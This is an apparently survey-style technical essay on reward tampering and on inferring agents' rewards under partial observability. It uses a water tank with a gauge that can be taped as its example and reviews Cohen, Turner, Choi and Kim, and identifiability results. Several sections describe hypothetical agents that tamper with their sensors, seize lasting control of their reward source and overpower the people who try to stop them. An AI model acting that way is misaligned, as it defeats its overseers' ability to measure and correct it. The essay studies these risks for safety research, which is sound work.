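For this to work, the reward function has to read the belief correctly. Everitt and colleagues describe two predictive models that hold the same belief, 90% for one state and 10% for another, but store it in opposite orders, as (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for one model would reward the opposite behaviour if training replaced that model with the other. An agent that foresees this has a reason to stop anyone from updating its predictive model. An agent built to plan as though its current model will stay in place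 avoids this problem, because it has no reason to influence later models. A reward function that misreads some beliefs can also be gamed, since the agent can seek out those beliefs.

The belief must also contain the relevant information. Training a model to predict observations encourages it to track the diamonds only if their positions will show up in some future observation. In the grid they do, because the agent's view is clear at the start and can become clear again. If a tank's gauge were taped from the beginning and there were no other way to check the water, this training would not encourage the model to represent the water.

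When the agent and the reward function share a sensor, the diagram has another path from the observation to the next reward, through the agent's next action, because the agent uses the observation to choose that action. How strongly this need for information deters tampering depends on what the agent still has to find out. The tank agent acts only once, so it loses nothing by taping its gauge. An agent that covered its camera with fake diamonds would have trouble finding the goal area if it did not already know the way. Ring and Orseau's reinforcement learner avoids this problem by altering only the reward. An observation-valuing agent may therefore keep its sensors accurate for as long as it needs them. Keeping sensors accurate is thus, on its own, only weak evidence that an agent values the state of the world.

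### Learning where reward comes from

The arguments so far assume that the agent's utility function is fixed. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) consider an agent that has to learn from experience what its reward depends on. They claim that the agent can never distinguish the reward signal from what the signal is about. If people send a large reward to show that they are satisfied with something, the agent may conclude that sending the reward was what satisfied them, and no observation can refute this.

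Michael Cohen explains the argument with a thought experiment in an interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly states how good the world is. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number in the image, and the agent receives that number as its reward. Two models explain everything the agent has experienced: a *distal* model, in which the reward is the number on the box, and a *proximal* model, in which it is the number in the camera's image. The two models make the same predictions as long as nothing comes between the box and the camera.

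The agent can test the distal model against the proximal model by putting a piece of paper with a different number on it in front of the camera. The agent then receives the number on the paper as its reward, contrary to the distal model's prediction. This result is almost inevitable because the agent's algorithm treats whatever signal arrives over the wire as reward. Once the agent accepts the proximal model, its best plan is to control what the camera sees and make sure nobody can ever interfere.

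In this argument, the agent itself infers its reward, and its hypotheses include both a world-state reward and an observation-based reward. Unlike an outside observer, it acts on its conclusion. Cohen sets out six assumptions behind the argument.

1. A sufficiently advanced agent is at least as good as a person at forming hypotheses about where its reward comes from.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, and so understands what information is worth.
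3. It does not begin with an overwhelming bias towards the distal model.
4. It can test the two models cheaply.
5. An agent with a rich enough set of actions could probably take lasting control of the source of its reward.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat a less capable opponent, including people who try to stop it, whenever winning is possible.

An example shows how the assumptions about planning, bias and the reward lost to testing work together. Suppose honest work earns the agent 0.5 per step, and controlling the camera would earn 1 per step if the proximal model is true. A conclusive test forfeits one step's reward, and N steps remain afterwards. If the agent gives the proximal model probability p, the test has an expected gain of 0.5 × p × N and loses 0.5, so it is worth doing when p exceeds 1/N. That threshold is one in a thousand with a thousand steps left, and one in five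 with five steps left. A long-lived agent therefore has a reason to test even a hypothesis it considers far-fetched, unless it has a very strong bias against it.

Cohen gives cases in which each of the main assumptions fails. An agent that has only ever played chess would find "reward comes from winning" vastly simpler than a hypothesis involving a planet, a computer and a memory cell, and would not test the alternative. An agent that cares only about the next few rewards would not find the test worthwhile. Cohen has also designed a pessimistic agent, which judges each plan by the worst model of the world that still fits its experience, so it never finds radically new plans attractive. If the agent and the person who rewards it are sealed in a room together, and the agent cares only about rewards it receives before the door opens, taking control of the outside world may be impossible or pointless.

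One of the interviewers suggested holding up the paper during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replied that the agent could then adopt a slightly longer proximal model, under which reward is what the camera sees except when someone has pressed the "doesn't count" button. This model fits the data as well as the distal model does. Enough such exceptions might make the proximal model so complicated that the agent would ignore it, and Cohen would like people to investigate this. The teacher who shows photographs of strawberries to the webcam and labels them "no" relies on the same hope.

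### Whether trained agents pursue reward at all

Cohen's agent tries to maximise reward from the start. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argues that reinforcement learning does not normally produce such agents. He calls an agent a *reward optimizer* if it reliably chooses reward over completing the task when it can have only one of them. This definition concerns the agent's choices, so it can apply to an agent with no internal representation of reward.

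Turner argues that in the most common training methods, reward adjusts an agent's network so that whatever led to the reward becomes more likely in similar situations. The agent doesn't need to think about reward for this to happen. Turner imagines a developer who presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts trash in a can. The robot is presumably processing information about trash and cans as it does this, so training strengthens those computations. Later the robot works out that the button changes its network. If it pressed the button itself, it would become more likely to press it again and would end up putting away less trash, so a robot that wants the trash put away has a reason not to press it.

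Training selects agents for getting reward, but Turner argues that this need not produce agents that want reward, just as evolution selected for reproductive success without producing creatures that pursue it above everything else. Selecting for reward also selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies it. If the goal in a training maze is the only red object, then selecting agents that earn reward also selects agents that reach red objects. Some theorems guarantee that certain learning algorithms end up with a reward-maximising policy, but they require the agent to try everything, and an agent that did so in the real world would soon destroy itself. Turner accepts that AIXI maximises reward, since Hutter defined it that way, but sees no reason to think that training makes real systems more like AIXI.

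Turner does not rule out agents that care about reward. If an agent already acts for the sake of reward, training will strengthen that motive, and he expects intelligent agents to care about reward a little, as many people do. His argument covers agents that learn policies directly, without planning in a learned model, and he had not analysed reinforcement learning that starts from a pretrained language model. That last case matters because such a model has read about rewards, graders and training before it receives its first reward, so training could strengthen its thoughts about them.

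In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen answers Turner with the example of an agent that must play a series of unfamiliar video games, fifty times each. To do well, it must find out during play what counts as success, and its only evidence is something like the score. It therefore has to treat some observation as information about its goal, and it can interfere with that observation. Cohen also considers evolution a poor comparison for training algorithms because it is slow and draws only on lives that people have actually lived, whereas a training algorithm can use a model of the world to test a policy in situations that have not happened yet. Sperm banks are too recent for evolution to have adapted people to them, but an algorithm with a decent model could account for them in advance.

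The video-game example shows that some tasks require an agent to learn its goal from a signal, but not that the agent must come to value the signal. The state-valuing tank agent also uses a reading as evidence, but if it taped the gauge as an experiment, it would learn from the resulting "full" reading only that the tape works. Cohen's agent draws a different conclusion from its piece of paper because its algorithm accepts the new number as reward, which by definition determines what it should pursue. Whether a trained network treats a signal as evidence or as reward depends on what training built into it. Cohen replies that an agent that simply wants to win at chess is the same as one that is certain reward comes from winning, and that the real question is how such certainty could arise. This seems right but incomplete, since Turner has answered that training strengthens computations about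 the task, and the agent may never consider where reward comes from.

Turner's argument does not establish the world-state hypothesis either. If selecting for reward selects equally for whatever correlates with it, then it favours robots that want cans to look full of trash as much as robots that want the trash put away, as long as the two go together. In Turner's example, one rule that training strengthens is to grab whatever triggers a trash detector near the centre of the robot's field of view. A photograph of trash could also trigger the detector. A robot that reached for the photograph might only be mistaken, but one that sought out photographs would value observations without ever having wanted reward.

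Everitt and colleagues state that they analyse only whether the training reward is the right one, not what the trained agent ends up pursuing. The other arguments about ideal agents have the same gap, since they all derive behaviour from a goal without showing how training would produce that goal. Experimenters could still test the arguments' predictions, for instance by giving trained agents a sensor to tamper with in a small grid world. An observation-valuing agent should tamper once it believes that tampering will work, that it gives up little by doing so and that it will not need the lost information later. An agent that leaves the gauge alone may want a full tank, or it may want a "full" reading and think there is less than a 40% chance that the tape will hold.

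## Methods for inferring rewards in partially observable environments

In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), an observer tries to infer an agent's reward from its behaviour. If the agent sees the whole environment, the observer needs only the agent's behaviour and a model of the environment. If the agent sees only part of the environment, the observer must also know, assume or infer what the agent believed at each step. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) distinguishes this problem from one in which the observer sees only part of the demonstration.

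### Turning choices into inequalities

Choi and Kim (2011) extended IRL to POMDPs in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments*, building on their 2009 results. Their observer knows everything about the POMDP except the reward, and looks for a reward function that makes the demonstrator's policy optimal.

In the tank example, suppose there is no tape, and the agent fills the tank when its belief that the tank is full is 0.5 but waits when its belief is 0.9. Let a full tank be worth w to the agent. Filling at 0.5 must be at least as good as waiting, so w − 0.3 ≥ 0.5w and w is at least 0.6. Waiting at 0.9 must be at least as good as filling, so 0.9w ≥ w − 0.3 and w is at most 3. Any w from 0.6 to 3 explains both choices. By the same calculation, if the agent instead gets v for a "full" reading, any v from 0.75 to 3.75 explains them just as well. Choi and Kim's method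 would never return this second kind of reward, because it searches only for rewards that depend on the state and the action.

A larger POMDP has infinitely many beliefs and policies, and therefore infinitely many inequalities. Choi and Kim first treat the case where the observer has the demonstrator's whole policy as a *finite-state controller*, a diagram in which each node prescribes an action and arrows lead to the next node after each observation. A company might have such a policy for an automated telephone service, written by its engineers, without knowing what reward function it optimizes. Choi and Kim check the inequalities only at beliefs the policy can reach, and compare the policy only with close variants of itself. The comparison that needs the most variants changes the action at a node and all the arrows that leave it. The one that needs the fewest, based on a theorem from POMDP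 planning, mostly redirects one arrow at a time. In a maze with 11 possible observations, the first needed about 4.6 × 10¹⁵ variants and the second 3,260.

Many rewards pass these checks. Choi and Kim choose the one that maximizes the total margin by which the agent's choices beat their alternatives minus a penalty for large or numerous rewards. In the tank example, the agent's two choices beat their alternatives by 0.5w − 0.3 and 0.3 − 0.1w, for a total of 0.4w. The rule selects w = 3 if the penalty is less than 0.4 per unit of w and w = 0.6 if it is more. The demonstrator's behaviour is the same in both cases, so the selected reward depends on how heavily the observer penalizes large rewards.

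Choi and Kim tested the method on five standard problems with between 2 and 129 states. In one, called Tiger, an agent faces two doors, one of which hides a tiger. It can listen, for a reward of −1, and hears the tiger behind the correct door 85% of the time. Opening the safe door gives a reward of 10, and opening the other gives −100. Choi and Kim judged a learned reward function by computing the best policy for it and scoring that policy with the true reward, since a function can be numerically close to the true reward and still produce a worse policy. In Tiger, a reward function that gave 5.68 for opening the safe door produced the optimal policy. Another was numerically closer to the true reward but gave 3.05 for listening, and its policy scored 1.02 instead of the optimal 1.93.

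On four of the five problems, the learned reward led to a policy as good as the demonstrator's. The exception was Rock Sample, in which a rover uses a noisy sensor to decide which rocks to collect. There, the demonstrator's policy was optimal under the learned reward, but so was another policy that earned 13.42 less under the true reward.

The result for a maze called Heaven/Hell is more revealing, although Choi and Kim count it as a success. One end of the maze is heaven, worth 1, and the other is hell, worth −1. The agent can find out which is which only by visiting a priest, so the demonstrator visits the priest and then goes to heaven. The learned reward instead gave 1 for certain moves, which together describe that route. A policy trained on this reward does as well as the demonstrator, but the reward is wrong about what the demonstrator wants, since the demonstrator visits the priest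 only to learn where heaven is. An observer trying to infer goals could easily mistake a step taken to get information for a goal.

### Working from a record of behaviour

Usually the observer has only a record of what the agent observed and did. Choi and Kim then reconstruct the agent's beliefs by starting from its initial belief and applying Bayes' rule to each recorded step. They also assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known *features* of the state and action, such as "the rover has sampled a good rock", so that only the weights are unknown:

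R(s, a) = α₁φ₁(s, a) + α₂φ₂(s, a) + …

The algorithms start with a guess at the reward weights, solve the POMDP for the reward those weights give, compare the resulting policy with the recorded behavior, and adjust the weights. Two of the three algorithms compare the expected total of each feature, while the other compares total reward.

With 2,000 recorded runs, the two algorithms that compare features matched the demonstrator on the four smaller problems. In Rock Sample, the demonstrator earned 21.11, and all three algorithms produced policies that earned at least 20 when given 11 features. When given 1,024 features, one for each combination of state and action, they earned −26.42, 17.83 and 19.05, and the worst-performing algorithm took more than eight hours to run. Choi and Kim built the 11 features by grouping the states and actions that have equal rewards under the true function, so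 the method did best when the observer already knew which rewards were equal.

*Bayesian IRL* needs one substitution to work in a POMDP, which is to put the agent's belief where the state used to be. Choi and Kim expected that Ramachandran and Amir's approach could be extended in this way. In the exponential rule, Q(a) becomes Q(b, a), the value of action a given belief b, and the observer multiplies across the record:

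P(R | record) ∝ P(R) × Πₜ P(aₜ | bₜ, R)

Evidence from several environments combines in the same way if the observer knows how each environment works, as *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows for fully observed problems. The usual reward class is again narrow. For instance, *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines rewards on features of the state and the action. Its main analysis also holds the transition probabilities fixed, and in a POMDP the observer would have to fix the observation function and the agent's starting belief as well. Planning is also computationally demanding, since the observer needs Q for every candidate reward at every belief in the record.

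Researchers have disagreed about how to summarise the resulting distribution over rewards. Ramachandran and Amir showed that an agent trained on the average reward has the lowest expected loss. But *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a survey, reports Choi and Kim's finding that the best policy for the average reward may contradict the behaviour the observer recorded. Choi and Kim therefore look for the single most probable reward. The average is also a poor summary of what an agent values. If half the probability is on "wants water" and half on "wants a 'full' reading", the average describes an agent that wants both to some degree, and the observer may have no evidence for such an agent.

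### Adding task constraints

*Task-Guided IRL in POMDPs that Scales* (Djeumou, Ellis and colleagues, 2023) deals with ambiguity differently. It requires the learned policy to earn as much as the demonstrator did under the inferred reward. Of the policies that meet this requirement, it chooses the one with the highest *causal entropy*, meaning the one most random at each step given what has happened so far. This avoids attributing patterns to the demonstrator that the demonstrations don't support. The algorithm alternates between finding the best policy for the current reward weights, with a bonus for randomness, and adjusting those weights. It raises the weights of features that the demonstrator encountered more often than the policy did and lowers the weights of those encountered less often.

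The observer can also add a rule in *temporal logic*, a formal language for statements about sequences of events, such as "never drive on gravel before reaching the goal". The learned policy must then obey the rule with a given probability.

Djeumou and colleagues wanted such rules mainly because the demonstrator may see more than the learner. In one experiment, the learner had to leave a maze while seeing only the walls next to it. When the demonstrator could see the whole maze, policies without memory or rules did 57% worse than when the demonstrator saw only part of it, and policies with memory did 18% worse. With a rule against entering trap squares, the demonstrator's extra knowledge made almost no difference. In a simulated village, a ground robot learned from 10 demonstrations of a driver who preferred roads to grass and grass to gravel. Only the learner with a rule against gravel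 kept off it.

The rules help a robot copy a task, but they also partly determine in advance whether it pursues a state of the world or an observation. If an observer required the tank to end up full with probability 0.9, the learned policy would fill the tank whatever the demonstrator wanted. The logic can also express rules about observations, so another observer could instead require a final reading of "full", which taping the gauge would satisfy. The reward is still a function of the state and action.

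Given a known reward, Djeumou and colleagues' planner found a policy for a game with 36,361 states within an hour, while the other planners they tried found none. Planning with a known reward is one step of inferring an unknown one. Earlier IRL methods for POMDPs had mostly handled tens of states, while their village environment had 3,350 states and 944 possible observations. The method still requires the observer to know the transition and observation functions, which they list as its main limitation.

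### Inferring the agent's model as well

All these methods reconstruct beliefs as if the agent understood its environment correctly. Suppose someone has secretly taped the tank's gauge, and the agent reads "full" and waits. An observer who knows about the tape, and assumes that the agent does too, computes the agent's belief that the tank is full as 0.5 instead of 0.9. Waiting at 0.5 is sensible only if a full tank is worth at most 0.6, so the observer concludes that the agent cares rather little about the water.

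*Inverse rational control* allows for such mistakes. Its developers, mostly neuroscientists who study animals, assume that the agent chooses the best actions according to its own model of the world, which may be wrong, and they infer that model and the reward together. In *Inverse Rational Control*, Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018) simulated an agent that forages at two boxes. Food appears and disappears in each box, and a coloured light unreliably indicates whether food is there. The agent knew the structure of the task but had some of the numbers wrong. In one box, for example, food appeared with probability 0.15 per step, but the agent thought it was 0.2. The agent also had private costs, such as 0.3 for pressing a button to open a box.

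The observer in this study sees the lights and the agent's actions, but not its beliefs. The algorithm starts with a guess about the agent's model and costs, and uses it to estimate what the agent believed at each step. It then revises the guess to better explain the actions given those beliefs, and repeats both steps. Wu and colleagues report that it recovered the simulated agent's model and reward.

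Kwon, Schrater and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, consider an observer who knows less about the agent. This observer sees the true state of the world and the agent's actions, but not the agent's observations, because some of the noise is inside its nervous system. The algorithm therefore has to imagine what the agent might have observed. It looks for the parameters θ, covering both the agent's model and its reward, that maximise

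Σₜ [ ln O(oₜ|sₜ; θ) + ln π(aₜ|bₜ; θ) ]

averaged over many imagined sequences of observations. The first term measures how plausible the imagined observations are in the true states, and the second how well the actions fit the resulting beliefs. Repeating the planning for every θ would take too long, so Kwon and colleagues train one neural network to act well for every θ in the family, and then search for the θ that best fits the agent.

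They tested this method on a simulated agent that sees a "firefly" blink once on a virtual plain and must stop near where it was, judging its own speed from the moving ground. With 500 runs of about 5 to 15 steps each, the estimated parameters closely matched the true ones. The method handles continuous positions and movements, but only by assuming that beliefs are approximately bell-shaped. Other researchers have applied related methods to people tracking a target on a screen. *Putting perception into action with inverse optimal control for continuous psychophysics* describes estimating a person's perceptual uncertainty, how much weight they give to avoiding effort, and how their model of the target's motion is wrong. Pitkow describes training an artificial neural network to forage and then using the approach to interpret its behaviour and internal activity.

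Inverse rational control allows a wider range of beliefs, but its reward functions still depend on the state and action, usually with a fixed form and a few unknown numbers. This can hide tampering in a new way. Suppose the observer considers only rewards for water, but allows the agent to believe that taping the gauge fills an empty tank with probability q. Taping is then worth 0.4 + 0.5q to the agent and filling the tank is worth 0.7, so taping is its best action if q is above 0.6. The observer could therefore explain every taping perfectly by concluding that the agent wants water and mistakenly believes that taping the gauge is likely to fill the tank.

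More data of the same kind may not help. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, discuss a theoretical result by Armstrong and Mindermann on learning both a reward and a model of the agent's decision-making from one stream of behaviour. A learner that prefers the simplest combination of the two will always have some unsatisfactory solutions available. The work on foraging and fireflies narrows the possible solutions by fixing the structure of the task and estimating only certain parameters, which is reasonable when the experimenters have built the task.

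### When the true reward is not on the list

The tank example shows what happens if the agent's actual reward is missing from the hypothesis space. Suppose the observer considers two possibilities, that the agent gets 1 for a full tank or that it cares only about avoiding the penalties for acting. The agent actually gets 1 for a final reading of "full". It acts before any reading, with a belief of 0.5, and chooses by the usual exponential rule with β = 20. Tape is sometimes available.

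| Reward | Probability of filling, without tape | Probability of taping, with tape |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for a full tank | 0.98 | 0.002 |
| Nothing but the penalties | 0.002 | 0.12 |
| 1 for a final "full" reading | 0.88 | 0.997 |

If the observer starts out considering the two listed possibilities equally likely and sees only a single taping, the probability that the agent cares only about penalties rises to 0.98. The observer would then predict that the agent will wait when there is no tape, but the agent will usually fill the tank.

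If the observer first sees the agent fill the tank ten times without tape, the evidence that the agent wants water is so strong that the observer will treat one taping as a slip with a chance of about one in 400. After 16 tapings, the observer would instead conclude that the agent doesn't care about the water, which is also wrong. If the observer had considered a reward for a "full" reading from the start, that hypothesis would have had a probability of about 0.25 after the ten fillings and 0.99 after a single taping.

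An observer who also estimates β from the behaviour can draw worse conclusions. No reward that depends only on the water can make taping the best choice, so the observer can explain frequent taping only by lowering β. This treats the agent as erratic when it is very reliably doing what it wants.

A reward defined only on states can reproduce the observation-valuing agent's reward if those states include the condition of the gauge, but somebody has to think of including the tape. In Choi and Kim's experiments, a richer set of features also made the search slower and the results worse.

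Skalse and Abate study a related error, where the observer is wrong about how the agent's behaviour follows from its reward. They consider agents that always choose the best action, maximise causal entropy, or follow the exponential rule. For each, they give necessary and sufficient conditions on how far the agent's actual policy can depart from the assumed model before the inferred reward becomes wrong. They argue that no realistic model of people will ever be entirely correct, so it matters whether a small error in the model causes a small or a large error in the reward. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) examines the same question for slightly altered policies and for wrong parameters.

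Skalse and Abate cite an empirical study by Chan and colleagues, which found that using the wrong model of behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred reward, and that improving the model reduces them. Freedman, Shah and Dragan studied observers who are wrong about which options the agent had, and found that the consequences are sometimes catastrophic. This applies to tampering, because an observer who doesn't know that the agent has tape would see it leave the water alone, record this as waiting, and underestimate how much the agent would do for a "full" reading.

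Economists interpret apparent noise differently. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys IRL alongside a branch of econometrics that infers preferences from sequences of choices. Both fields arrive at the same exponential formula, but in the econometric version the decision-maker always chooses the best action, and the choices look random only because the analyst sees less of the situation than the decision-maker does. An observer who took this view of the tank agent would ask what it was responding to, which is a better question than how often it makes mistakes.

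Rawat and Rust also explain why large applications avoid beliefs. The largest application they know of inferred the route preferences of Google Maps users from 110 million trips, using a model with 360 million parameters and fully observed states. A planner that represents each of d continuous quantities by N points must handle Nᵈ combinations. A belief over 11 states consists of ten independent numbers, so using ten points for each gives ten billion combinations. Rawat and Rust discuss neural networks and random sampling as ways to reduce this burden, though neither removes it in general.

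A more basic check is whether the agent is maximising anything at all. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, adapts a test from economics to find out whether an adversary's radar is adapting intelligently to a drone that probes it. The test checks for contradictory choices. If a shopper buys one basket when a second was cheaper, and on another day buys the second when the first was cheaper, no sensible preference explains both purchases. The economist Sydney Afriat proved that if the choices contain no cycle of this sort, some utility function explains all of them, and he showed how to construct a family of such functions. The test can reject every utility function of a given kind, whereas a method that allows for mistakes can always explain contradictory choices as noise. But the analyst still has to decide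 what the utility depends on, and an agent that consistently values its gauge reading, rather than what the gauge measures, would also pass.

Some researchers have widened the list of rewards instead. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (2024) goes beyond rewards on single states to rewards that depend on what happened earlier. *Decoding reward–curiosity conflict in decision-making from irrational behaviors* describes a method that estimates from an animal's choices how strongly curiosity, as well as reward, drives it at each moment. An observer could add r(o) and ρ(b) to R(s) in the same way and compute a probability for each. The calculation will favour one of them only if the behaviour comes from situations in which they predict different actions, and they predicted the same actions in the ten fillings without tape.

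## Which experiments can tell the hypotheses apart

An observer learns little about what the tank agent wants by watching it fill the tank when it has no tape, because an agent that wants a "full" reading would usually do the same. Watching for longer may not help. Theorists have worked out what observers can learn from behaviour in one environment, and how much more they can learn by changing the environment.

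### What one environment leaves open

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give the observer every advantage. The agent sees the state and chooses by the exponential rule, and the observer knows β, the agent's exact policy π, and the probability of each next state after each action. This observer still can't recover the reward. Whatever function v of the state the observer picks, the reward

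R(s, a) = (1/β) ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s, a) v(s′)

leads to the policy π. The *discount factor* γ sets how much less a reward counts if it comes one step later. Only the first term reflects the agent's behaviour. The other two work like a deposit on a bottle. The agent pays γv(s′) when it moves to s′ and gets v(s′) back at the next step, when that is worth exactly what it paid. Whatever the agent does, its total changes by the same amount, so it has no reason to act differently. Researchers call this kind of change *potential shaping*.

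With 10 states and 4 actions, a reward function of this kind consists of 40 numbers. The policy provides only 30 independent numbers, since the probabilities of the four actions in each state must add up to 1, so the ten values of v remain free. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, explains that behaviour shows which actions look better than others in the same state, but not how much of an action's appeal comes from its immediate reward and how much from what it leads to. For example, a tank agent that gets 1 if the tank ends full would behave identically to one that gets its whole reward when it acts, equal to the probability that its action will leave the tank full. Economists often get around this by assuming that they know the reward for one action in every state, as the tank example does by setting the reward for waiting to 0.

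Skalse and Abate describe a second kind of ambiguity, which arises when the reward may depend on the next state. An observer can move reward between possible next states as long as the average reward after each action stays the same. The two hypotheses about the tank differ in this way if the reading counts as part of the next state, because converting r(o) into R(s) replaces the rewards for the readings with their average.

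If the agent follows the exponential rule and the environment stays the same, neither ambiguity matters, because every reward the observer might infer ranks all policies correctly. This is no longer guaranteed if the transition probabilities change, even in a single state. Skalse and Abate prove that the rewards consistent with the old behaviour can then be as far apart as their distance measure allows. Introducing tape is a change of this kind.

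### Changing the environment

The obvious way to tell the hypotheses apart is to watch the agent in more than one environment. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) separates the ambiguities that this can remove from those that never affect a choice, such as the scale of the reward. In the paper's example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may also like a square y, but only enough to pass through it when that adds no steps. A maze with different walls shows that it does like y, and another shows that it prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4.

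An experimenter who could make any action lead to any state could measure the rewards of 100 states to within 0.01 of the range from worst to best in about twenty experiments. In Amin and Singh's method, the agent first chooses between pairs of states until its favourite and least favourite are known. In each remaining state, it then chooses between staying put and a gamble between the best and worst states, and the experimenter adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent. The method needs few experiments because each one tests many states at once.

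Real experimenters can change much less, so Amin and Singh also consider one who can only build walls in a 10-by-10 grid, where one square is worth 10 and five others are worth 1. They tried 1,300 combinations of a single maze and a standard inference method, and even the best misjudged the reward of some square by more than 5. They instead propose choosing each new maze so that even its least informative result rules out as many reward functions as possible. They prove that this rule needs only slightly more experiments than the best possible strategy.

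Cao and colleagues prove that observing an agent with the same reward in two environments determines that reward up to a constant, provided the environments' transition probabilities or discount factors differ enough. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a calculation that tests whether two environments differ enough. Randomly generated pairs of environments passed the test all 100 times. A grid in which 40% of the agent's moves did not go as intended also passed when paired with the same grid at 20%.

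These results assume that the agent sees the state. Extra environments of this kind would not separate the two hypotheses in the gauge example, because the equivalence between them, R(s) = Σ O(o|s) r(o), contains no transition probabilities. If the experimenter changed the penalty for filling, the reliability of the pump or the starting level, an agent that gets 1.25 for a "full" reading would still match the state-valuing agent. To tell the hypotheses apart, the experimenter has to change the observation function or give the agent a way to change it.

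A less accurate gauge would also tell the hypotheses apart. Suppose the gauge is right only 70% of the time, and the agent knows this. Filling the tank now raises the chance of a "full" reading from 0.5 to 0.7, so an agent that gets 1.25 for that reading gains 0.25. This is now less than the penalty of 0.3, so the agent's best choice is to wait. The state-valuing agent still gains 0.5 by filling the tank.

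### What a single choice is worth as evidence

Suppose the agent acts before any reading and the probability of each choice is proportional to exp(5 × value), so β is 5. The agent's choices then have these probabilities, with a reward of 1 under either hypothesis:

| Options | Choice | State-valuing agent | Observation-valuing agent | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tape | Wait | 0.269 | 0.378 | 1.4 to 1 for observation |
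| No tape | Fill | 0.731 | 0.622 | 1.17 to 1 for state |
| Tape available | Wait | 0.231 | 0.100 | 2.3 to 1 for state |
| Tape available | Fill | 0.629 | 0.164 | 3.8 to 1 for state |
| Tape available | Tape | 0.140 | 0.736 | 5.25 to 1 for observation |

The last column is the ratio of the two probabilities, and the observer multiplies their odds by it under Bayes' rule. An observer who starts at even odds and sees the agent fill the tank when no tape is available becomes 54% confident that the agent values the water. If the rival hypothesis is a reward of 1.25 for the reading, the confidence stays at 50%. If the agent fills the tank when it could have taped the gauge, the observer becomes 79% confident that it values the water. If the agent tapes the gauge once, the observer becomes 84% confident that it values the reading. Scaling the rival reward by 1.25 makes these last two results slightly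 stronger.

Ten fillings without tape give odds of 5 to 1 for the state hypothesis, and one taping cancels those odds. An observer would typically need five or six independent choices with tape available to reach odds of 99 to 1 for the true hypothesis, but about 170 without it. No number of choices without tape would be enough against the scaled rival.

These figures depend on β. One taping gives odds of 1.4 to 1 with β = 1 and about 410 to 1 with β = 20. The direction of the evidence is more robust than its strength. Skalse and Abate prove that an observer who uses the exponential rule but misjudges β gets only the scale of the reward wrong. If the observer's model of the agent is wrong in some other way, the inferred reward still gives the right best policies as long as the agent chooses the best action most often, but it may rank the other policies wrongly. The most useful fact for an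 observer who isn't sure how reliably the agent chooses is therefore which action the agent takes most often when tape is available.

### Three experiments

*Math for AI safety*, a 2026 introduction for mathematicians, describes testing an agent under many small changes to its environment, such as fixing a variable, flipping it, or hiding some of the agent's observations. Its test case is a thermostat, which pursues its target temperature only while the mechanisms around it stay the same. This approach suggests three experiments for the tank.

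The first experiment offers the agent a way to alter the sensor, as with the tape. Only an agent that values the sensor's reading should want to use it.

The second experiment is to tell the agent that the sensor is wrong. Suppose the gauge reads "full" and both agents wait. The experimenter then tells them that the gauge is stuck on "full". The state-valuing agent's belief that the tank is full drops from 0.9 to 0.5, so it should now fill the tank. The observation-valuing agent will get a "full" reading whatever it does, so it should keep waiting. A stronger test is to reverse the gauge so that it usually reads "full" when the tank is empty, because filling the tank then makes the observation-valuing agent less likely to get the reading it wants.

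The third is to offer the agent an outcome it will never observe. The experimenter could take away the final reading, or offer to fill a second tank that has no gauge and that the agent will never see again. The state-valuing agent should still pay 0.3 to fill the tank, while the observation-valuing agent gains nothing by paying.

With β = 5, and with the agent knowing about the change before any reading, the probabilities are:

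| Experiment | State-valuing agent fills | Observation-valuing agent fills | Filling favours state by | Best evidence for observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tape available | 0.63 | 0.16 | 3.8 to 1 | Taping, 5.25 to 1 |
| Gauge stuck on "full" | 0.73 | 0.18 | 4 to 1 | Waiting, 3 to 1 |
| Gauge reversed | 0.73 | 0.03 | 25 to 1 | Waiting, 3.6 to 1 |
| No final reading | 0.73 | 0.18 | 4 to 1 | Waiting, 3 to 1 |

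Waiting is weaker evidence than taping because an agent can wait for many reasons, including not caring about anything. An agent that cared only about avoiding penalties would wait in every row, so experimenters would need to show separately that the agent fills tanks when a working gauge will show the result.

Experiments that break the gauge cannot entirely replace experiments that offer the agent the tape. Rolland and colleagues prove that if some part of the state changes regardless of what the agent does, then no number of environments identifies the reward. For example, an agent may like sunny days, but its choices won't show this if it can't affect the weather. If only the experimenter can break the gauge, an observer can find out that the agent ignores the water while the gauge is stuck, but not whether the agent prefers a stuck gauge to a working one, which determines whether it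 would use the tape.

None of the three experiments separates the state-valuing agent from one that values its belief that the tank is full, as long as that agent's beliefs are accurate. Experiments that offer the agent information are better at distinguishing the two.

### Ignorance, false beliefs and means to an end

An agent may leave the gauge alone only because it doesn't know that it could tape the gauge. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a worst case in which a robot that is wrong about a person's options concludes that the person made the worst possible choice, and learns roughly the opposite of what they want. Some mistakes of this kind do much less harm than others, so observers may be able to favour the safer ones.

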